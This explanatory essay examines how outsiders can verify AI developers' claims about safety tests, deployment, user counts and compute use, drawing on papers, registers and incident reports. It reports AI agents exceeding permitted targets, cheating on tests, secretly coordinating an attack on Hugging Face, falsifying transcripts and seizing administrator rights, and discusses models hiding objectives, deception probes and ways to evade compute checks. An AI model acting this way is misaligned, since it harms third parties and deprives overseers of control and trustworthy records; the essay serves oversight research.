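When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it announced a score of 99.9 percent, the same as ARC Prize's adapter result. The two figures probably come from one measurement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published its results on launch day, so OpenAI could have taken the number from there. The measurement is independent of OpenAI, but the match is not further evidence that the score is correct.

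ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort with each of two harnesses, and the twelve runs cost about $359,000. A regulator could afford to repeat such a test for every major model, but few university groups could.

Outside safety figures are harder to match with a developer's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its public products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time.

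AISI tests for the same tendency by having the model look for a hidden string, called a flag, in a simulated computer system, with rules on how the model may reach it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of runs. The rates for the other four models ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. With that many runs, chance could move GPT-5.4's rate by about three percentage points in either direction. If AISI ran the other models about as often, its results do not show a real difference among the three OpenAI models it tested.

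OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is almost four times as high as that of AISI, the government institute. Both figures could be correct, because the tests differed. OpenAI chose especially hard problems and planted a tempting second flag outside the permitted target, while AISI counted any prohibited shortcut across its own tasks. OpenAI also had no reason to make the older model look good, since a high rate for GPT-5.6 Sol makes the new model's rate of zero more impressive.

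The difference would matter under a rule with a pass mark. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the lowest safety grade for any system whose rate of unsafe actions is 20 percent or more. If these results counted as rates of unsafe actions, GPT-5.6 Sol would get the lowest grade on OpenAI's test but not on AISI's.

### A gap too large for chance

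Suppose a developer reports that its model misbehaved in 10 of 1,000 runs, or 1 percent. An outside evaluator repeats the test and finds 40 cases in 1,000, or 4 percent. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.007

The gap of 0.03 is about 4.3 times as large. If both sides had measured the same thing, chance would produce a gap of this size only about once in 60,000 comparisons. The evaluator can therefore rule out bad luck, but not an innocent explanation. Suppose the model never misbehaves on tasks it can solve and misbehaves on 10 percent of those that are impossible:

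| | Developer's runs | Evaluator's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour on solvable tasks | 0 of 900 | 0 of 600 |
| Misbehaviour on impossible tasks | 10 of 100 | 40 of 400 |
| Total | 10 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |

The model behaved identically in both tests, so the whole gap comes from the choice of tasks. A developer who wanted a low figure could choose solvable tasks on purpose, and the evaluator would need the results for each task, not just the two totals, to detect it.

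The standard error also assumes that the runs are independent. Testers often run the same task many times, and a task that leads a model to misbehave once will probably do so again. Suppose each side used 20 tasks of its own and ran each one 50 times. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the standard error by the square root of that, about 2.4. The gap is then about 1.8 standard errors instead of 4.3, and chance could plausibly explain it.

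Raza and colleagues propose that testers record the exact version of the test data, the settings that control how the model generates text, and the scoring method, so that others can repeat the test. A multiple-choice test, for example, can be scored from the probability the model assigns to each possible answer or from the answer it writes, and the same model can get different scores. Some companies do not give customers all of these probabilities, so an outsider may be able to repeat only the second method. Developers can also test a different version of the model from the one customers get. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 48 percent applies to a version without the usual safeguards, and someone who tested the public product might find a much lower rate.

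### Inspecting OpenAI's logs

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit known weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders could not repeat this test, because most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The agents also influenced each other, so a new test that isolated them would probably not reproduce what they did.

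OpenAI opened its records to two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They describe the inspection in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

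OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the attack. Like HMRC's checks on claims that look risky, a sample chosen this way cannot be used to estimate how common a behaviour was. After METR raised this kind of limitation, OpenAI added a broader set by searching for every agent that had used the message board.

METR tested the coverage of this set with a small record linkage. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its files had written well over 95 percent of the messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that the set covered a little over 90 percent of activity on the board.

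The records showed that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those given an impossible task. Someone who repeated the test with only solvable tasks might therefore have found little wrong.

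These findings come from an outsider, but the records came from OpenAI, and the agents had partly written them. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found fake entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious experiments, and saw no sign that an agent had managed to erase evidence of its actions. But OpenAI has reported that agents later broke into its systems and by 19 July had administrator rights over the machines that held the message board. OpenAI copied the board's contents the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the contents in any important way, but it cannot rule this out.

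An AI agent with enough access could change both its answer and its log, whereas an employee cannot edit the wage form that an employer files. Logs are therefore better evidence if the developer stores them where the agents cannot access them.

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The copies missed a lot of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which made deceptive acts sound more innocent. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it lied in its analysis. One way to test for this would be to have another company's model analyse the same transcripts.

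OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. The researchers did not examine the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in at OpenAI or the company's plans to prevent another attack. They also did not check OpenAI's own report on the incident, which they had not seen before it came out. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that it disclosed in the text any removal that was important to its conclusions.

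METR also acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wants investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and would consider requiring this by law after serious incidents.

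According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to go further and establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Claims about what a model would never do

Some safety claims are hard to check even if tests can be repeated without limit. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that tests of behaviour can measure bias or show that a model has an ability. For example, a model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can. But they object to using such tests as proof that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during the test produces the same results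 as one that has none.

The arithmetic that scores a pair in record linkage also measures the strength of this objection. A clean test multiplies the odds that a model is honest by the ratio of an honest model's chance of passing to a hiding model's chance of passing. If both always pass, the ratio is 1, and even a million clean runs provide no evidence of honesty. If an honest model always passes but a hiding model fails once in 1,000 runs on average, the hiding model would pass 1,000 runs in a row about 37 percent of the time, for a ratio of 2.7. It would pass 5,000 in a row only 0.7 percent of the time, for a ratio of about 150.

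The argument is therefore decisive only if a model recognises every test and never makes a mistake. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use, so the worry has some basis. The agents in July were far less careful than that. They believed that a grader would read their transcripts, yet they left a record of their plans that ran to tens of thousands of messages.

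The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* makes a similar objection to GPT-6 Astra's score of zero. Its author cannot rule out that the model only pretends to share OpenAI's aims, and argues that it could pass many of the company's published tests even if it were pretending. Even if a model does not recognise tests, how much a zero shows depends on the number of runs. No cases in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and no cases in 1,000 with up to about 0.3 percent.

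Seth and Sankarapu compare what 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents call for with what outside evaluators can check. Of the seven they examine most closely, California's SB 53 gets the worst rating, because its claims about catastrophic risk presume access that outside evaluators generally lack. These ratings depend on the researchers' own reading of each text.

They want evaluators to examine the inside of a model as well as its answers. One method, a linear probe, is a simple formula trained to detect deception from the numbers inside the model as it runs. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. But deception may be rare in normal use, so most flags could be wrong, as in the search for noncitizen voters. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, only about one flag in eleven will be right.

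In another experiment, teams with tools for examining a model's internals were better at finding its hidden objective than a team without access to its data. That comparison does not separate the effect of the tools from the effect of data access. Seth and Sankarapu themselves consider these methods too immature to settle the matter alone. They propose adding them to the access that developers already grant voluntarily before a release, so developers could still refuse.

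### Licensed verifiers

Several American states have begun to regulate outside evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe a proposed new kind of body: a licensed group of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. The main measures differ in whether a developer has to use one:

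| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | The state approves verifiers, but developers need not use them |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | A pilot scheme with up to five verifiers |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Became law July 2026 | Yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 |
| US Congress, FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Assessments every six months by federally licensed verifiers |

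Of the three state laws, only the Illinois one requires developers to undergo an audit. The audit covers their assessments of catastrophic risk, which an auditor could check by reading documents, without repeating any tests.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the verifier examined. This is sensible, but it means a yearly audit could soon be out of date. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-6 on 2 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. An audit of GPT-6 would have been two versions behind within eleven weeks. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want checks to continue after release, using incident reports and evidence from real use.

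A licensed verifier is not independent if the developer chooses it, pays it and controls what it can publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings had already begun to threaten the evaluators' independence. They propose separating the payer from the evaluator by having an intermediary collect and distribute the money. Choosing models and tests at random, as HMRC chooses research claims, would also stop a developer from preparing only for the tests it expected.

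### Tests that keep the model and questions secret

Even a trusted verifier may have trouble running a test. The developer does not want to hand over its model's weights, and the evaluator does not want to hand over its questions, because the developer could train its next model on them. Confidential computing, a feature of the latest AI chips, is meant to solve this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that both sides first inspect and agree on the code that will run the test. The developer then supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the questions, but neither sees the other's input. The chip runs the code, and both sides learn only the final result.

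This would have prevented some of the confusion over ARC-AGI-3, because the two sides would have had to agree on a harness before seeing a score. It would not help with a model that recognises tests, or with a poorly chosen set of tasks. If both sides see only the total score, it could even make a poor choice harder to notice, so the agreed code should also report results for each type of task. A result also does not show that the developer later released the same model. Showing that would require separate proof of which computation ran.

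The UN board warns that confidential computing would probably not withstand every attack by a government. It suggests that rival states build and guard neutral data centres together. New chips with stronger built-in checks are another option. The most optimistic experts told the board that these chips could be in large-scale production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought them impossible.

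## Deployment figures and public registers

A safety test covers one version of a model, so the result matters to the public only if people are using that version. Developers may report which model is in use, where it is used, and how many people or companies use it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, a chatbot's listing in the French app store shows that people in France can install it, but not which model writes the answers or how many people use it.

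### What Chinese companies file

China has the nearest thing to a state register of deployed AI models. Its interim rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file the service's details with the regulator. The rules do not define those conditions, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the requirements apply to every AI service open to the public.

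A company files with the national regulator if it offers its own model. If its app only calls a model that someone else has filed, it registers with the local office instead and does not have to submit a security assessment.

According to Pi and colleagues, the file for a large model includes the company's licence, the name of the person responsible, the model's design and data sources, its safety measures, the list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company must also state where in its product people can access the model and how many use it each month. On paper, the regulator receives information on all three claims, but the company supplies every figure.

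Officials then test the model. Applicants hand over two kinds of test account, one with the service's additional content filters and one without, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau. Officials can use these to see whether the model itself declines a question or a filter blocks the answer. The provincial office checks the documents and runs its tests, and the national regulator repeats both steps before it issues a filing number.

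The likely yardstick is a national standard that took effect in November 2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which Pi and colleagues describe as the benchmark in practice. It sets these pass marks:

| Test | Questions drawn | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | At least 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks |
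| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything about Chinese history or politics. But under the standard, the company writes the questions and may also use a bank of risky questions to improve the model. If the same questions appear in the test, a high score shows mainly that the model has learned them.

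The 31 risks also differ from those that worry European and Californian legislators. Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values, such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. None concerns a model's abilities, such as hacking, so a filing number is not evidence that a model lacks them.

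It is hard to tell how strictly officials apply the standard. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that one company's model failed its first round for unclear reasons and passed after some guesswork. Pi and colleagues could not observe how regulators check the technical documents, or whether they have enough staff to do it.

### What outsiders can learn from the filings

An official's test result is an independent record, but the public sees only that the service passed. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), issued on 20 November, that 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had completed registration by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. In ten months, the number of registered apps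 more than doubled and the number of filed services grew by two-thirds.

These totals count approvals, not services in use. They are cumulative, so they may include services that have since closed. Some local governments also reward registration. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, which gives companies a reason to register algorithms that hardly anyone uses.

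China also keeps an older list of algorithms, and confusing it with the list of filed services would produce a large error. In November 2025 the algorithm list had 5,822 entries, of which 67.3 percent, or about 3,900, were for generative AI services, five times the number of filed services a month later. The algorithm list is organised by what a product does for its users, whereas a large-model filing covers the underlying model. The number of entries also does not indicate a company's importance, since Tencent had 33 on the algorithm list and DeepSeek had two.

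For each algorithm, the published list gives little more than its name and category, the company, the product, the purpose and a filing number. The regulator releases the list in batches of Word documents, so anyone who wants to search all of it has to combine them first. The regulator holds the monthly user figures but does not publish them.

The filing number can still serve as a linkage key. The November notice requires every generative AI app already online to display the name of the model it uses and that model's filing number, or the app's own registration number. A researcher could collect these from a random sample of apps and look them up. An app with no number, or with one that belongs to another company's model, would be worth investigating. Because the developer writes the label, the check would not catch an app that displays a filed model's number but sends questions to a different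 model.

The register is less reliable on model versions. In September and October 2026, the regulator recorded changed details for only one of the more than 1,100 services already on file. Companies must report changes to filed information within ten working days, and developers often update their models. Either very few of those updates changed anything a company has to report, or companies did not report the changes. Either way, an outsider cannot use the register to tell which version people were using on a given day.

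Some deployments never enter the register, because the interim rules exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank that runs a downloaded model for its own staff therefore has nothing to file, and neither does a Chinese developer whose service is available only abroad.

Britain's register is a searchable public database covering central government and some other public bodies. Pi and colleagues found about eighty records in it by 2025. Each record should name the model and its version and describe how often the body uses the tool, but nobody verifies the entries, and bodies face no penalty for missing or outdated ones. In 2022 two police forces published a record of a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse and promised to assess its impact before deploying it. By 2025 the record contained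 neither the assessment nor any sign that the project was on hold, which Pi and colleagues learned from other sources.

### Counting ChatGPT's users in the European Union

Neither register publishes a count of a chatbot's users, but the European Union's Digital Services Act requires one from online platforms and search engines. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives an average of 185.6 million monthly active recipients of ChatGPT search, the chatbot's web-search feature, for the six months to 30 September 2026. Earlier figures, two of them reported by Search Engine Land and one by Search Engine Journal, show how fast the count has grown:

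| Six-month period | Average monthly recipients in the EU |
|---|---|
| Before October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| To March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| To September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| To March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| To September 2026 | 185.6 million |

According to Digital Watch's summary of the law in *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe*, a recipient is a user who actively views or interacts with the service. For a search engine, that means someone who submits a query and sees results. A person who uses ChatGPT only to rewrite emails, without any web search, should not count. The total number of recipients can therefore rise without any new ChatGPT users if OpenAI makes ChatGPT search the web for more of the questions people already ask.

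OpenAI itself calculates the number of monthly ChatGPT search recipients in the EU and does not explain its method on the page. If a person uses the service on a phone with an account and on an office computer without one, OpenAI will count two recipients unless it can tell that they are the same person. If there were no such duplicates, the figure would mean that about two in five people in the EU use ChatGPT search each month.

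The count has legal consequences because a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can face the act's strictest rules. The figure for September 2025 was more than twice that. In April 2026 the European Commission was still assessing whether those rules should apply to ChatGPT (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). On 31 August it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot to come under the rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*).

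The accuracy of the count hardly mattered for that decision. The latest figure at the time was 159.1 million, so OpenAI could have counted every person three times and still have been over the threshold. A gross exaggeration is also unlikely, because a lower number would have kept the company out of the stricter regime. The figure is much weaker evidence for questions that depend on its exact size, such as whether ChatGPT search has more European users than a rival. OpenAI warns that the figure is only for complying with the act and that nobody should rely on it for other purposes.

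Outside scrutiny is likely to increase, because services in the strictest category must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027 as the deadline for ChatGPT to meet the additional duties, so its first audit is still to come. An auditor with access to OpenAI's logs could recount the recipients for a sample month and check how many duplicates remain.

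### Why user totals do not compare

OpenAI has usually described its worldwide audience in weekly users of ChatGPT as a whole, while the European figure counts monthly users. Dividing the European figure by the worldwide one would therefore reveal little about Europe's share. If 100 people use a chatbot in a four-week month, 60 of them every week and 40 only once, the monthly count is 100, but the average weekly count is 60 plus a quarter of 40, or 70. The European figure also leaves out people who never trigger a search, and it averages six months, so it lags behind the current number when a service is growing.

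Chinese totals often use a third unit, registered users. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports that the city's leading models have 1.439 billion registered users. That exceeds China's population, so many people must have several accounts or have signed up for several services. The city also reports 746 million calls a day to its companies' models, about one for every two accounts, which suggests that most accounts are idle on a typical day.

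| Figure | Who counts | What one unit is | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search, under EU law | OpenAI | A user of the search feature in an average month | European Union |
| ChatGPT, in company announcements | OpenAI | A user of any feature in a week | World |
| Beijing's leading models | Not stated by the city | An account ever opened | Not stated |
| Chinese filings | Each company | A monthly active user | Not published |

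None of these figures shows which model people used. A chatbot's operator can send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, and each user counts once whichever model answers.

### How many businesses use AI

At least two sources outside the developers measure how many companies use AI. The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI recently, and Ramp, a payments company, calculates what share of its business customers pay for AI products. Ramp's share has been much higher than the bureau's. The two sources differ in which businesses they cover and in what they count as use, so Ramp's figure is not necessarily the better estimate for the whole country, even though payment records can be more accurate than a manager's memory.

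An invented example shows how to separate the two causes. Suppose that technology firms are 10 percent of all businesses but half of a payments company's customers, and that 60 percent of technology firms and 10 percent of other businesses pay for AI:

| Step | Calculation | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payments company's customers | Half of 60% plus half of 10% | 35% |
| All businesses, same definition | One-tenth of 60% plus nine-tenths of 10% | 15% |
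| All businesses, narrower survey question | Two-thirds of 15% | 10% |

The last step assumes that the survey asks only about AI used to produce goods or services, and that a third of the paying businesses use AI only for office work, such as drafting job advertisements. Those businesses truthfully answer no. Coverage accounts for 20 points of the 25-point gap between the payment figure and the survey, and the definition accounts for the other 5, even though every record and answer is correct.

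Payment records can understate AI use because they leave out businesses whose staff use free chatbots or pay for them with their own cards. They can also overstate it, since a payment shows only that the business bought access, and a subscription that nobody opens still counts as use.

Reweighting the customers to match the national mix of industries and sizes would remove part of the coverage problem, but businesses that choose a new payments company may be keener on technology than others of the same kind. Linking would be more informative. The Census Bureau could match the payments company's customers to its own survey by employer tax number and see how many paying businesses had answered no. Each comparison would then involve the same business, so coverage could no longer explain the difference.

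### Use inside the developer

When a developer runs a new model only for its own staff, there are no customers to survey, no payments to trace and no app-store listing to check. This internal use can be large. A count of ChatGPT's users would have missed the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a register of public services would not have listed the unreleased model that most of them ran on.

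*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that China's exemption for AI not offered to the public covers internal research and use. A Chinese developer can therefore use a model internally for months before filing anything. During an inspection, the regulator may ask a provider about its training data and algorithms, but only for services the rules already cover.

California's SB 53 goes further, requiring developers to give officials, but not the public, summaries of their judgement of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries need not include the number of copies of the model running, the systems those copies can reach or how much of the company's work they do.

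In the European Union, a developer's notice that a model has reached the compute threshold can reveal that the model exists before anyone outside the company has used it. The notice does not describe what the company then does with the model internally.

Incident reports could fill part of this gap, but only after something has gone badly wrong. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues, who compared the Californian and European reporting rules and found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. An agent's failed attempts to leave its test environment might therefore never appear in a government file, even if they happened every week.

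Internal use consumes computing power. If a developer reported almost no internal use while most of its chips were busy with neither training nor customers' questions, it would have to explain what those chips were doing. But an inspector would need a record of how the developer divides its chips among these tasks to raise the question, and satellite images and electricity meters do not provide one.

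## Proposals for an independent record of AI compute

An inspector would learn more about how a developer uses its chips from a record kept by someone else than from the developer's own. Income tax shows how much difference it makes when someone other than the taxpayer also reports the income.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

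Employers, banks and other third parties reported about 95 percent of all income, and people evaded tax on only about 0.3 percent of it. More than a third of the income that no third party reported was missing from tax returns. The true share is probably higher, since auditors can't find cash that left no trace. The audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that no third party reported, but had no effect on how much they declared of the rest. This suggests that wage earners comply mainly because they cannot hide their wages, rather than because they are unusually honest.

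Most proposals for checking a developer's compute figure try to find the equivalent of an employer.

### Registers of chips and their locations

Companies that make or sell chips could be a second source of data, alongside AI developers. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes an international directory of chip owners that starts at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Monitors would count what each plant produced, follow the chips through cutting and packaging, and record each chip's serial number and owner. If a batch disappeared on the way, the last company known to have held it would be responsible. Owners would report resales and breakages, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the directory.

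A national register could start sooner. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, argues that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use its existing powers to require a notice each time someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. Such a register would give an upper bound on the compute a developer could have used, but would not show what the developer did with its chips.

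A register also goes out of date when someone moves a chip without reporting it. Several designs would therefore check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a server at a known place. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within four thousandths of a second of sending the signal, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light.

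The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could use a machine in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, refers less precisely to a "feasible but non-trivial cost". CSET's preferred system also includes physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, which may partly explain the difference. Under that system, one body would be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales, and a trusted third party would run the servers.

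Technology for checking the location of AI chips is close to ready. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans location checks for specialist cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date. The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not one data centre from another nearby. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, timing checks also reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse before installation.

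### Reports from cloud companies

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company records the hours so it can charge for them. That record is the closest equivalent to an employer's wage form, and reporting it to a regulator should cost little because it already exists. Baker and colleagues would require organisations that own large clusters of chips to declare them, and organisations that use such clusters to declare what they use them for.

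A bill shows how long a developer had the chips, but not how heavily the developer used them or whether they were used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

### Measuring the computation

Other designs try to record the work itself. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check a developer or a government without the others:

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
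|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own log of its activity | Chip suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power use and similar readings, plus repeats of declared work | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
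| Whistleblowers | Staff who come forward | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff whom inspectors question | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Each layer has to establish that the developer described its declared work accurately, that this work followed the rules, that the known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no large data centres are hidden. A developer that cheats will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, it would hide a data centre.

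Shavit describes in detail how chips could record their own activity. A large model does not fit on one chip during training, so each chip holds part of the model's weights, which change with every training step. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause training, copy those weights to the developer's storage and save a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. Any change to the copy would produce a different hash, so the developer could not later substitute other weights without being detected. The timing has to be random because a developer who could predict it could load a harmless model just before each copy was made.

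Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 and uses some of them for a 30-day training run of almost 10^25 FLOP. If the chips worked at full speed, the run would need about 3,800 of them. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in that time. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run is therefore:

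0.038 × 0.95 ≈ 0.036

If inspectors examine 63 chips, the chance that at least one holds evidence is:

1 − (1 − 0.036)^63 ≈ 0.90

That comes to about 770 chips a year. At a more realistic 35 percent utilisation, the run would occupy nearly three times as many chips, so 22 inspections a month would be enough.

A snapshot is incriminating only if the chip saved it after the run passed the legal limit. Shavit's calculation therefore covers only runs that use at least twice the permitted compute. To catch a run that has just reached the limit, inspectors would have to set their target at half the limit and examine about twice as many chips.

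Because the hash alone does not show how the developer trained the model, the developer would also have to keep a transcript containing the settings, the data in the order it was used and a series of saved versions of the model. An inspector would pick pairs of consecutive versions, repeat the segment of training between them and compare the results, allowing for small differences caused by the hardware. If a transcript had 1,000 segments and 5 percent were false, an inspector who repeated ten would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one false segment, and one who repeated 50 would have about a 92 percent chance. Repeating 50 segments would take about 5 percent of the original compute.

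This arithmetic assumes that a false segment always fails the test, which is not yet true. Researchers have forged transcripts that passed an early version of the test. A developer determined to hide a run might use more compute on the forgery than on the run. Shavit calls for better tests and suggests that inspectors keep some secret, so the developer would have to submit its transcript before knowing which tests it would face.

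This method's overhead includes pauses during training, storage for saved models that may each take up terabytes, and repeated computation. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent.

Other methods would reveal less about the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Developers could still use the chips to answer users' questions, which requires sending only text, but could not efficiently use them in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Alternatively, a tamper-proof processor attached to each chip could compare the chip's memory with the work the developer had declared. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version of this processor would take less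 than two years to design and test and could then be added to existing chips.

But they judged that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. A year later, Baker and colleagues expected that states could still get around both the chip-based and the device-based layers. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology, and inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if developers let them in.

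### What nuclear inspectors can weigh

Baker and colleagues adapted their list of checks from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Shavit points out that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, just as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

Nuclear safeguards begin with an inventory. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of material, receives 200 and ships 150, it should hold 550. The operator measures the stock, and the government reports the figures to the IAEA. When one plant ships material to another, both record the amount, so the agency can compare the sender's figure with the receiver's. Inspectors count containers, weigh some of them, take samples, and leave seals and cameras between visits.

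The books rarely balance exactly. If the measured amount at the plant above is 549.2 kilograms, 0.8 kilograms are unaccounted for. That gap would be unremarkable if the measurements were typically wrong by a kilogram, but worrying if they were accurate to within 0.1 kilograms.

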